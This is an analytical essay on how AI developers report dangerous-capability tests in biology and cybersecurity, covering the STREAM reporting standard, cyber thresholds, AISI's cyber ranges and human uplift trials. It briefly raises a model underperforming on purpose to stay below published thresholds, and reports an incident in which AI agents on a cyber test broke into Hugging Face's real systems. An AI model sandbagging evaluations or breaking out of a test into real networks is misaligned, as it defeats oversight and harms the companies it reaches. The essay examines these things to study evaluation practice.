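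Google's cyber verdict on Gemini 3 Pro was again easier to follow. The model solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, which put it over the alert threshold. But it solved none of 13 new and more realistic challenges from start to finish, and Google took this as confirmation that the model was still below the capability threshold. Google did not say how many of the 13 the model would have had to solve to change the verdict.

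According to ConductAtlas's summary of the card for the next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google treats a model below the alert threshold as having an acceptable safety profile. Google therefore relies on the alert to decide when a model needs closer attention, but it has not published what would trigger the alert in biology.

Google's public statements do not show whether Gemini 4 Argon, announced in September 2026, set off the alert. On its Gemini 4 page that November, Google DeepMind wrote that it had designed Argon to refuse harmful requests while preserving legitimate scientific research. A developer might add such a safeguard because a model is dangerous or as a precaution.

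### What STREAM asks for

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, published in August 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, after consulting 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups. It assesses how well a developer reports its tests, so a developer could satisfy it while using poor tests or drawing the wrong conclusion from them.

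| Group | What the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The danger each test concerns, any results that would rule the capability in or out, and a sample question and answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | The number and type of questions, the source of the grading criteria, and how people or models graded the answers |
| Model elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards active during testing, and the techniques for drawing out the model's ability |
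| Model performance | Typical or maximum scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | Who the human participants were, how they scored and how their test differed from the model's; without a human baseline, the reason and another comparison |
| Results interpretation | The conclusion and the evidence for it, falsification conditions, predictions for future models, time allowed for interpretation before release, and notable disagreements |

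The first and last groups both concern which results would matter, but at different levels. A developer can state what score on a single test would rule a capability in or out, as Anthropic did for most of its tests of Claude Opus 4. A falsification condition applies to the overall conclusion, so the developer should state what combination of results would have changed its verdict and whether it registered that condition in advance. Reed and colleagues add that the most important condition is the one that would have led to a higher risk rating.

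In October 2025 they used the standard to compare Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro with those on Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. Righetti, who had criticised OpenAI's tests of o1-preview, helped write both the standard and the comparison. For most tests, two of the three authors scored the reporting separately before all three discussed the result. Because of time constraints, only one made the initial assessment of the Gemini report. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment.

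| Report | Most criteria met, at least partly, for any one test |
|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 applicable |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 applicable |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 applicable |

Of the three developers, only Google gave labelled confidence intervals for its virology score, but it left out the expert score that OpenAI and Anthropic both included. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were partly met by at least one developer. None met the other seven, which included sample questions, full details of elicitation, and concrete falsification conditions.

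OpenAI and Anthropic came closer than Google to stating what would change their verdicts. OpenAI had indicative thresholds but kept them internal, while Anthropic published a threshold for each test but did not explain how the results would combine into a different verdict. All three reports predate the standard, so they could not have followed it. The comparison also uses a small sample from companies that were already among the more open. Reed and colleagues' overall impression was that reporting had become more detailed over time.

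### What secrecy can justify

Developers have good reasons for leaving some details out. The most serious is information hazard, the danger that publishing true information will help someone cause harm. McCaslin and colleagues also warn of attention hazards, where publication draws attackers towards an idea they might have overlooked. Google gave a reason of this kind when it withheld the details of its threat models for Deep Think "to prevent misuse". An attacker who knew which steps the model helps with and which it fails on would know what to ask it and what to look for elsewhere.

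Reed and colleagues suggest two further reasons. Published questions may end up in later models' training data and inflate those models' scores, and elicitation details may be commercially valuable as well as useful to attackers.

None of this explains the missing human baselines. Reed and colleagues found average expert scores for Google's tests in published papers, so Google could have repeated them without revealing a pathogen, a procedure or an answer that could leak into training data. The only real difficulty was the virology test's different format, which a short note could have explained.

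Falsification conditions are a harder case, because some would be dangerous to publish in full. A condition that named a pathogen and the step on which a model must succeed could give an attacker useful information. But Google could have stated how many bottleneck steps a model would have to handle, and how reliably, without naming them. For Deep Think, it could have said what increase in an attacker's estimated chance of success would count as crossing the threshold, since it had already asked its experts for such estimates. Anthropic published numerical thresholds for its tests of Claude Opus 4 without publishing the test questions.

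Publishing the numbers carries a subtler risk. If a threshold ended up in training data, a model inclined to underperform on purpose could learn what score to stay below. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers show details too sensitive to publish to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. Reed and colleagues gave credit for such statements in their comparison, so a developer could protect its secrets without losing marks.

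A developer may also object that its verdict depends on many pieces of evidence, which no fixed rule could combine properly. Reed and colleagues accept that this may be justified while the science of testing is young. They ask only for an indicative set of results that would signal substantially more risk than expected, which the developer could revise as it learned more. Google could provide this and still leave the final decision to its experts.

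A statement of what would change the verdict is most needed in biology, because the most realistic tests there are the most dangerous to publish. Google can safely publish scores on general laboratory questions, but not the attack scenarios that led to the alert for Deep Think. Readers therefore see the results that mattered least to Google's verdicts. Such a statement would let them check the verdicts without seeing the scenarios.

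## Cyber tests at OpenAI and Anthropic

The best-known error in cyber testing came from trusting a low score. In 2024 Meta published the benchmark CyberSecEval 2, reported weak scores, and concluded that language models had "a ways to go before performing well on this benchmark". It thought the models were unlikely, in their current state, to change how people attack or defend software. Google's Naptime project later got far better results from GPT-4 Turbo on the same benchmark.

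When Google's researchers let the model use tools and reason step by step, its scores rose from roughly 5–25% to 75–100%, depending on the task. Meta had tested without these aids, which no competent attacker would give up. In CyberSecEval 3, Meta listed their absence as a limitation but tested models the same way again.

Those models are long obsolete, but the episode remains the standard example of weak elicitation because the tasks stayed the same and only the testers' effort changed.

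### Verdicts without a passing mark

OpenAI and Google define a dangerous level of cyber ability in their frameworks, while Anthropic's February 2026 policy does not. This table gives a shortened version of the wording that Anterola and colleagues collected.

| Developer | Cyber threshold |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Removes bottlenecks to cyber operations at scale, by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice |
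| OpenAI, Critical | With tools but no human help, finds unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems and builds working attacks on them; or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets, given only a general goal |
| Google | Gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Anthropic | None. An earlier version of the policy named the ability to enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks, but said the exact threshold was "not clear at present" |

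A hardened system is one whose owners have added protections beyond the usual ones. Anterola and colleagues point out that OpenAI's thresholds are based on what a model can do, whereas Google's threshold is based on the harm a model adds compared with a world without generative AI. The same model could therefore reach OpenAI's High threshold and stay below Google's.

In 2025 OpenAI said its models lacked dangerous cyber abilities because they could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level capture-the-flag challenges and could not solve realistic cyber ranges unless testers gave them the solution code. But deep research, its web-searching agent from that February, solved 70% of the professional challenges without using the internet. OpenAI did not say what share would have been sufficient, so nobody outside the company could tell how far short 70% fell.

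The failures on the ranges were better evidence, because a model that needs the solution code can hardly automate an attack from start to finish. But under the wording OpenAI adopted that April, a model can also reach High by finding and exploiting flaws, without running a whole operation. Capture-the-flag challenges test something close to that skill, so the range failures could not make up for the lack of a pass mark on those challenges.

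Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 was no clearer. It called network challenges its key indicators of catastrophic cyber risk. Opus 4 solved the one easy challenge and one of the three medium ones, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved none of the four. Anthropic also tested the models on three cyber ranges, where it gave them additional software for carrying out attacks. It reported that Opus 4 achieved "generally higher performance" on all three but gave no number. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already passed two of them, so Opus 4 must have done fairly well.

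Anthropic nevertheless ruled out catastrophic risk. It may have been right, since solving two of four challenges is a modest result on a tiny test. But the indicator it had singled out as most important had risen without changing its conclusion, and Anthropic did not say what score would have changed it. Its policy at the time did not provide one either, because it had put off defining the threshold.

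Greenblatt made much the same complaint about the saturated cyber tests of Claude Opus 4.5. He suggested that Anthropic either name a threshold or admit that it was no longer judging whether its models had passed the dangerous level, only guessing that they had not. In February 2026 Anthropic removed the cyber category from its policy. It still runs cyber tests, but as Anterola and colleagues observe, the policy no longer commits it to apply safeguards in response to the results. A low score has no formal effect either, so this is not the asymmetry that critics allege.

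### OpenAI's move to High

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, when it applied the label to GPT-5.3-Codex as a precaution, as it had done in biology with ChatGPT agent. A year earlier, deep research's 70% score had arguably not ruled out the danger, but OpenAI could still cite failures on the cyber ranges.

In March, OpenAI also applied similar safeguards to GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general-purpose model rather than a specialist coding tool, according to ai-productivity.pages.dev's *GPT-5.4 System Card*.

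OpenAI rated the next model, GPT-5.5, High rather than Critical. *GPT 5.5*, by thezvi, quotes the company's reason, which was that the model could not develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many hardened systems without human help. A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. This reason is more useful than "sufficiently succeed" because it describes something a tester could observe. But it covers only one of the two routes to Critical, and either is enough to qualify.

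OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol at High too. Its card described the GPT-5.6 models as "a meaningful step up in cybersecurity capability" that did not reach the highest level of its framework. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models before release, reported in *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that the model found and exploited serious zero-days in several real systems, which goes well beyond solving puzzles with planted flaws. OpenAI's verdict could still be correct, because the highest level requires exploiting flaws of every severity in many hardened systems, and a few successes do not show that. How many successes would be enough is a matter of judgement.

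In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was involved, but that an unreleased model, since deactivated, also played a key role. The accident showed, as no benchmark could, that models could carry an attack from a test into a real company's network. It did not show that Sol alone met the Critical threshold, because the other model also took part and the threshold concerns hardened targets.

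### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, states that recent internal tests and expert assessments had led the company to conclude "last night" that it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra does meet the threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

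Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop exploits for flaws that are already public. OpenAI then worried that the model might have seen the answers in training. Critics accuse developers of doubting tests just after alarming scores, but OpenAI did not use its doubt to dismiss the result. It built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public only between June and August 2026, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also discovered and used two zero-days during the test.

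It is unclear how much of the perfect score came from memory. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), Astra succeeded in 31.5% of its attempts on what appears to be the same newer test. Leaked answers could explain the difference, but so could harder flaws or a different scoring method.

Tests run by experts matched the wording of the threshold most closely. Astra took control of a computer through a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI reports in the Astra card that the second task took less than 12 hours. On a strict reading, one browser and one operating system might not count as "many" critical systems, but OpenAI resolved that doubt in favour of the higher rating.

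It did so even though the outside evidence was mixed. Irregular also tested Astra, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, later tested both models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The table compares their results with OpenAI's ratings.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber rating | High | Critical |
| FrontierCyber: attacks on real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
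| FrontierCyber's seven hardest challenges | 0 | 0 |
| CyScenarioBench: long attack scenarios solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| CyScenarioBench: average success rate | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic challenges: single skills | 22 of 22, in an earlier assessment | 20 of 22 |
| Zero Energy: completed runs in which the model succeeded | None | 11 of 11 |

The weaker model scores better on the Atomic challenges, which probably means the challenges have become too easy to separate the two models. Sol solved 15% of the FrontierCyber challenges here, compared with 19 of 197, or about 10%, in Irregular's earlier assessment. Irregular may have changed the challenges or given the model more resources, so it is safest to compare models tested in the same round.

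Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports that most of the medium and hard FrontierCyber challenges remained unsolved. Since both conditions for Critical mention hardened systems or targets, a developer that wanted to keep Astra at High could have cited those findings. OpenAI gave more weight to its own experts' results, which were more alarming.

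The higher rating required stronger safeguards, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it built them. It initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. OpenAI attributes a two-week pause in some of its training to the Hugging Face break-in, not to test scores. It restarted its largest held-back training run on 28 August, four days before it announced the Critical rating. The incident and the scores came so close together that outsiders cannot say how strictly OpenAI would have acted on the scores alone.

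### Ratings since October

OpenAI has since rated three more models Critical. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, from 5 November, introduced a model trained to find exploitable flaws and develop fixes. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the model developed working exploits for 948 known Linux flaws, against 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol with the same software. OpenAI also says the model found 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classified as high severity.

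On ExploitGym, the test that agents were taking when they attacked Hugging Face, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, which was rated High, scored 32.1%. Astra scored 42.4%, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. The ratings rise with the scores, but that does not show whether OpenAI uses a threshold on this test or, if it does, where between 32.1% and 42.4% the threshold falls.

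GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol followed on 17 November. Infobae reports that Astra succeeded in 53.5% of attempts and Sol in 50.5% on OpenAI's test of flaws made public from June to August. OpenAI had built the test to keep answers out of the training data, but by November the flaws had been public for at least two and a half months. Unless the new models' training data end before June, some of their gain over the first Astra could again come from memorized answers.

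Irregular's results point to a smaller gain or none. GPT-6.2 Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems, but it did not break into any fully protected target, and it still solved none of the 15 hardest challenges. thezvi reads Irregular's results as showing no improvement over the first Astra and OpenAI's own results as showing a moderate improvement. He notes that OpenAI has no level above Critical. A higher cyber score can therefore still lead to stricter safeguards, but not to a higher rating.

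OpenAI acknowledges that the tighter restrictions on GPT-6.2 limit some legitimate research, and that the new models are less useful than the first Astra even for permitted cyber work. Because OpenAI sells its models to programmers and security teams, its acceptance of these limits is better evidence of good faith than the label alone.

### AISI's simulated networks

AISI's earlier cyber range, The Last Ones, is the 32-step company network whose results Anterola and colleagues used. cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that no publicly released model had finished the range before April 2026.

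That month Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 runs, and in May a newer checkpoint (a later version saved during training) finished it in 6 of 10. *AISI Evaluates OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 finished it in 2 of 10 and failed a simulated attack on industrial controls. These samples are so small that, if the two Mythos checkpoints were equally capable, the newer one would still get at least six of their nine combined successes nearly one time in five. Luck is a much less likely explanation for the change from no model finishing to several finishing.

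In a disagreement about ratings, thezvi judged Mythos to be Critical in cybersecurity and GPT-5.5 to be High. The two models scored nearly the same on this range in April, and GPT-5.5 did better on AISI's shorter expert tasks, solving 71.4% of them. AISI's results therefore give little support for putting the models in different categories, though thezvi may have had other evidence.

The simulated network in The Last Ones had no defenders to monitor it or shut the model out after a mistake. A completed run shows that a model can link many steps together, which is necessary for a large attack, but it doesn't show whether the model could do so before a security team noticed.

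AISI spent five months on its next range, Zero Energy, which it meant to be harder. The security company SpecterOps helped, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no route planted by its designers. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, explains that the aim was to see whether models could find their own route in a network that experts had designed to be secure.

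AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 of the runs it finished, and a technical fault ended the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. A typical run took about 15 hours and cost about $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with about 43 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

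Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) sets out a long list of caveats. Some of them mean that the test was easier than a real attack:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.
- The network had automated protection, but no security team and no response to incidents.
- One of the usual Windows security features was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked the newest patches.
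- The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks.
- A configuration error let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside.

The last of these matters most. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's admission that the models started from "a position of assumed compromise", though without any login details. The results are therefore little evidence of whether the models could break into a well-defended company. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

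The results may also understate the models' abilities. Better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guide could each have improved the results, which AISI regards as a minimum. AISI published these caveats alongside its reasons the results might overstate the models' abilities, as a reader would want a developer to do in a system card.

Zero Energy is useful evidence about OpenAI's ratings. The two models that solved it every time are rated Critical, and the one that never did is rated High. An independent tester found a large difference between models on either side of the boundary OpenAI had set three months earlier. The caveats about defenders and the starting position weaken the claim that Astra could beat a hardened company, but they don't explain why Sol failed in the same simulation. Peter Haigh, the National Cyber Security Centre's deputy technology chief, calls the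 result a significant step up but says it does not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

### Why cyber ratings rose further than biology ratings

At the lower threshold, biology scores changed OpenAI's verdicts sooner than cyber scores did. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology in July 2025, seven months before it treated any model as High in cybersecurity. It was also no quicker to respond to strong cyber scores. The first High rating in biology came about ten months after o1-preview's expert-level result on ProtocolQA, while the first in cybersecurity came a year after deep research scored 70%.

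OpenAI's cyber rating rose from High to Critical in about seven months. But its leading models have been rated High in biology since July 2025, and in November 2026 the company was only beginning to prepare for Critical in that area.

A likely reason is that cyber tests can come closer to the dangerous task. A browser on an isolated test machine can have the same flaw as browsers on millions of other machines, so testers can let a model find the flaw, build the attack and run it without hurting anyone. They then report the flaw to the software's maker. Biology has no safe equivalent, so OpenAI has to rely on tasks less like the dangerous one, such as predicting viral evolution.

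If the size of the gap is what matters, artificial cyber tests should have influenced ratings no more than biology questions did, and they mostly didn't. In 2025, a score of 70 per cent on capture-the-flag challenges did not lead to a High rating. GPT-5.5 completed a simulated company network in 2 of 10 runs and was not rated Critical. The rating rose after Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in real, hardened products.

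GPT-5.6 Sol fits the explanation less well, because it too had exploited zero-days in real systems but stayed at High. The gap between exploiting a zero-day and meeting the threshold was smaller than any comparable gap in biology, but someone still had to decide how many systems count as "many" and how much protection makes a system "hardened". Irregular and OpenAI's experts both tested Astra against well-protected software, but only OpenAI's experts reported breaking through, perhaps because the two groups meant different things by "hardened".

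OpenAI also narrowed the gap by how it worded its thresholds. Its cyber thresholds describe what the model can do, while its High threshold for biology describes how much the model helps a novice. A test can demonstrate an ability directly, but to demonstrate help, testers have to compare people working with and without the model. If OpenAI had defined High in biology as the ability to diagnose faulty laboratory protocols as well as an expert, o1-preview might have crossed it in 2024. Google describes cyber risk in terms of uplift too, so turning a cyber score into expected harm requires a risk model with many uncertain inputs. This explanation has limits, because OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology also partly describes what the model can do alone, and no model has reached it.

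Commercial interest may have made the cyber rating easier to accept. Companies pay for a model that finds flaws in their software, so a high cyber score also helps sell the model, as the launch of GPT-6 Cyber suggests. Nobody can openly sell help with pathogens, although OpenAI does sell a biology model to approved laboratories. Commercial interest can only be a partial explanation, since the Critical rating also brought delays and restrictions that made the product worse.

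Anthropic's case shows that a realistic test is not enough to change a verdict. AISI ran The Last Ones on Mythos Preview much as it did on GPT-5.5, and Mythos finished it slightly more often. OpenAI had a Critical threshold for judging such a result and had to explain why GPT-5.5 fell short of it. Anthropic could choose to restrict Mythos, but its February policy contained no cyber threshold, so the number of successes in the ten runs made no formal difference under that policy.

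## Human uplift trials and how each side reads them

Developers and sceptics who call benchmarks poor proxies often cite uplift trials as the better test. Most trials other than Anthropic's own have found small gains or none. How reassuring these results are depends on how small a gain each trial could have detected.

### The early trials

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024) tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students on the knowledge needed to create a biological threat. Some people in each group had only the internet, and the rest also had GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 higher for completeness than experts without it. Students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 and 0.41 points higher. None of these gains was statistically significant, so chance alone could plausibly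 have produced them.

The research organisation RAND had teams plan a biological attack on paper. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) found that one model slightly lowered the quality of the plans and another slightly raised it, but neither difference was significant. The teams used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help. The study had only 15 groups of three people, and Mouton and colleagues wanted future studies to include more researchers and more models to make them more sensitive. Walsh (2024), reviewing this report and another early experiment, warned policymakers not to treat the findings as conclusive.

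In *Measuring Skill-Based Uplift from AI in a Real Biological Laboratory*, Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) tested novices in the laboratory rather than on paper, having them try to make bacteria produce proinsulin, a precursor of insulin. They saw hints that models helped, but with ten participants only a very large effect could have been statistically significant.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

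*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger trial, run from June to August 2025. Righetti was one of the paper's two senior authors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, helped fund the trial. Staff from all three companies helped with design and operations, but the funders had no authority over the design.

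The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from the three companies. These models included o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and they ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The trial is therefore a later check on the verdicts the companies had reached about those models that spring.

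Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five harmless tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory, safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from. Hong and colleagues preregistered their main measure, the share of people who completed all three core tasks (marked with an asterisk below).

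| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting accurately | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 |
| Growing cells* | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA* | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 |
| Producing a harmless virus* | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

Four people with models and five without them completed the core tasks. None of the differences in the table is significant. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference in growing cells was significant (79.7% with models, 62.5% without), but one significant result among many comparisons is weak evidence by itself.

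Other measures were more favourable to the models. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and 21 of those steps were reached by a larger share of the group with models than of the group without them. The group with models also successfully grew cells about six days sooner.

Because so few people finished, the researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in an unplanned analysis. They estimated that models multiply the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have slightly reduced that chance or more than doubled it. A 1.4-fold increase on each of three independent tasks would compound to about 2.7-fold, but the same analysis estimated only a 1.32-fold increase for the whole core sequence, with similar uncertainty.

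### What the trial could have detected

Statistical power is the probability that a trial will find a significant difference if a real difference of a given size exists. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, expecting 18.8% of people to finish the core tasks without models and 40.4% with them. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The tasks were much harder than anyone expected, so there were few successes to compare.

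With the actual group sizes and a base rate of 6.6%, the trial had 80% power only if models more than tripled the share of novices who finished, to about 21% (20% to 22%, depending on the statistical test). Since the internet group had five successes, the group with models needed at least 13 for a significant result. If models multiplied the completion rate by 1.4, to about 9%, a trial of this size would find a significant difference only about one time in ten.

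Hong and colleagues give similar figures, estimating that the trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of finishing with model help and 73% power to detect a tripling. The trial would probably have missed a doubling, even though it would raise the completion rate to about 12% and produce nearly twice as many capable novices.

"No significant difference" is therefore weak evidence of safety, and the Bayesian reasoning used for benchmark scores gives a rough estimate of its strength. The observed result, four successes against five, is about 0.4 times as likely if models double the odds of success as if they have no effect. Someone who began with a 20% probability that models double the odds, and otherwise expected no effect, should lower it to a little over 9%. For a tripling, the result is only about 0.16 times as likely, and the same 20% would fall to about 4%. These calculations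 use only the main result, and including the individual tasks, four of which favoured the models, would make both reductions smaller.

A developer can therefore fairly cite the trial as evidence that mid-2025 models did not transform what novices could do in a laboratory, but not as showing that the models gave no meaningful help.

### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested models of the same generation and found a much larger effect. The study, by SecureBio and the AI evaluation company Scale AI, used eight sets of biology problems that people could complete on a computer. Ten people without science backgrounds answered written questions, sometimes with models and sometimes without. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer coding problems either with models or without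 them.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them. This figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the change if read as a ratio of percentages. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a ratio of roughly 3.5. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline.

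The effect is still much larger than any in the laboratory, where the largest was an odds ratio of about 1.8, for growing cells. The computer study had weaknesses, including the small number of people who answered the written questions, but these seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Both results can be true because the studies measured different things. A participant in the computer study could get full marks by submitting a model's answer, and about four in five asked a model for a direct answer at least once. On most of the tests, the best model working alone outscored the people who used models. The study was therefore close to an ordinary benchmark with a person relaying the answers. It does show that novices can get much of a model's knowledge out of it, which answers one objection to benchmarks, that novices would not know what to ask. But it did not test hands-on lab work, such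 as keeping cells alive.

The time available also mattered. Participants had at most 90 minutes for each virology question, so a model that found the relevant facts quickly was a great advantage. People in the laboratory trial had eight weeks, long enough to find many of the same facts with a search engine. One result from the computer study fits this explanation. On a long virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key scientific paper, and the advantage disappeared. People with models scored 53.4% and people without them 58.2%. (A mistake in the instructions makes this task less reliable than the others, but both groups of participants received the same instructions.)

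The models also made mistakes that novices could not easily catch. In the laboratory, people with models submitted their first requests for DNA-assembly materials sooner, but did not request the correct ones any sooner. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, which may be why DNA assembly was the only task on which the group with models did worse. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, probably because video shows technique better than text does.

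The gap between the two studies supports developers who discount high benchmark scores. Hong and colleagues had chosen the models for their strong results on tests such as ProtocolQA and the Virology Capabilities Test, but the models did not have a large effect in the laboratory. The scores still deserve some weight, because the best estimate of uplift per task was positive. The evidence that the models helped was clearest for growing cells, which depends on practical skill. This counts somewhat against OpenAI's claim in 2024 that models cannot replace hands-on laboratory skills.

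### The sceptics' case

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin et al.) argues that research on AI and biological risk is immature and often speculative, and that the available studies do not show an immediate danger. The paper predates the laboratory trial, whose results largely support its caution. Much of its argument depends on tacit knowledge and on physical bottlenecks that a chatbot cannot remove.

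Participants in the laboratory trial did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the tasks into one project. A real attempt could therefore fail at more points. But a model might also help with purchasing or organisation, so the trial could understate uplift as well as difficulty.

The evidence on tacit knowledge is less favourable to the sceptics. Hong and colleagues had expected novices to find growing cells difficult because people usually learn sterile technique from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only group succeeded. If tacit knowledge is a smaller barrier than sceptics think, knowledge that a model can put into words matters more. But a model can also help less with growing cells, since many novices can already do it without one.

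Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports another reason for doubt: few people with the skill to carry out a biological attack want to do so. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences each year, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. If this argument is right, crossing a capability threshold is less dangerous than it seems. But it is not evidence that a model has stayed below the threshold, because the threshold concerns how much a model would help attackers, not how many people would attempt an attack. Those who worry about AI reply that a capable model could make people with both skill and motive less scarce.

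Transformer also quotes SecureBio researcher Jasper Götting, who sees a stark difference between receiving a synthesised answer and searching for its pieces. The computer study supports his point about answers, but the laboratory trial does not settle how much those answers help someone who then has to do the laboratory work.

### Does a null result expire?

Critics of the laboratory trial can reply that its models are out of date. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, scores well above o3 on the Virology Capabilities Test. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, noting that newer biology systems make fewer errors and that people may become better at using models. Their participants had received only four hours of training in using them.

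This reply treats the two results differently, but for a sound reason. If an old model gives novices substantial help, a stronger successor probably will too, so a positive result remains useful. A null result becomes less informative as models improve, and developers should not apply it to a new model without arguing that it still holds.

How quickly the null result loses value depends on what held people back. Better models could correct the wrong DNA sequences, which might help novices do much better at assembling DNA. Improvement on written tests would probably help less with sterile technique or judging cells by eye, unless models also became better at demonstrating technique or guiding people through images. A critic who says only that the models are old has not shown which of these limits newer models have removed. If the models' age were enough to dismiss a null result entirely, it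 would rule out null results from almost any careful trial, because at the present pace of releases the models tested will be old by publication. This trial was published six months after its last session.

### Where critics commit the reverse fault

A critic makes the reverse mistake of counting only alarming results if they dismiss the laboratory trial because it was small and its participants used models poorly, but treat a high score on a virology benchmark as proof of danger. If 13 people with models had finished instead of four, the critic would surely have cited the trial, even with the same number of participants and the same models. They would have had better reason to cite it than any multiple-choice test. If 13 successes would have raised the probability of danger, four must lower it, even if only a little.

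A critic can avoid this fault and still want stronger safeguards. They can accept that the trial's null result makes a large effect on novices less likely, but argue that a possible doubling is too dangerous to leave unaddressed.

Zhang and colleagues come close to overstating their results. They write that models may be materially lowering the barrier of specialised expertise and tacit technical knowledge, although their participants did no laboratory work. They also say that whether the results carry over to physical laboratories is an urgent open question, which is the more accurate reading of their evidence.

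A developer makes the corresponding mistake if it rejects benchmarks because they leave out laboratory work, then treats any null result from a laboratory as conclusive. The size and age of an uplift trial with reassuring results deserve as much scrutiny as the limitations of a test with worrying ones. Developers can avoid this mistake by reporting both the effect a trial found and the largest effect it could plausibly have missed.

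### The trials in system cards

When Google cleared Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it cited a laboratory trial with novices. This was probably the trial by Hong and colleagues, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro and had help from Google DeepMind staff. Readers could not check the numbers until the paper appeared in February 2026. Gemini 3 Pro was also newer than any model in the trial, so Google needed other evidence that the result applied to it, and its red-teaming provided some.

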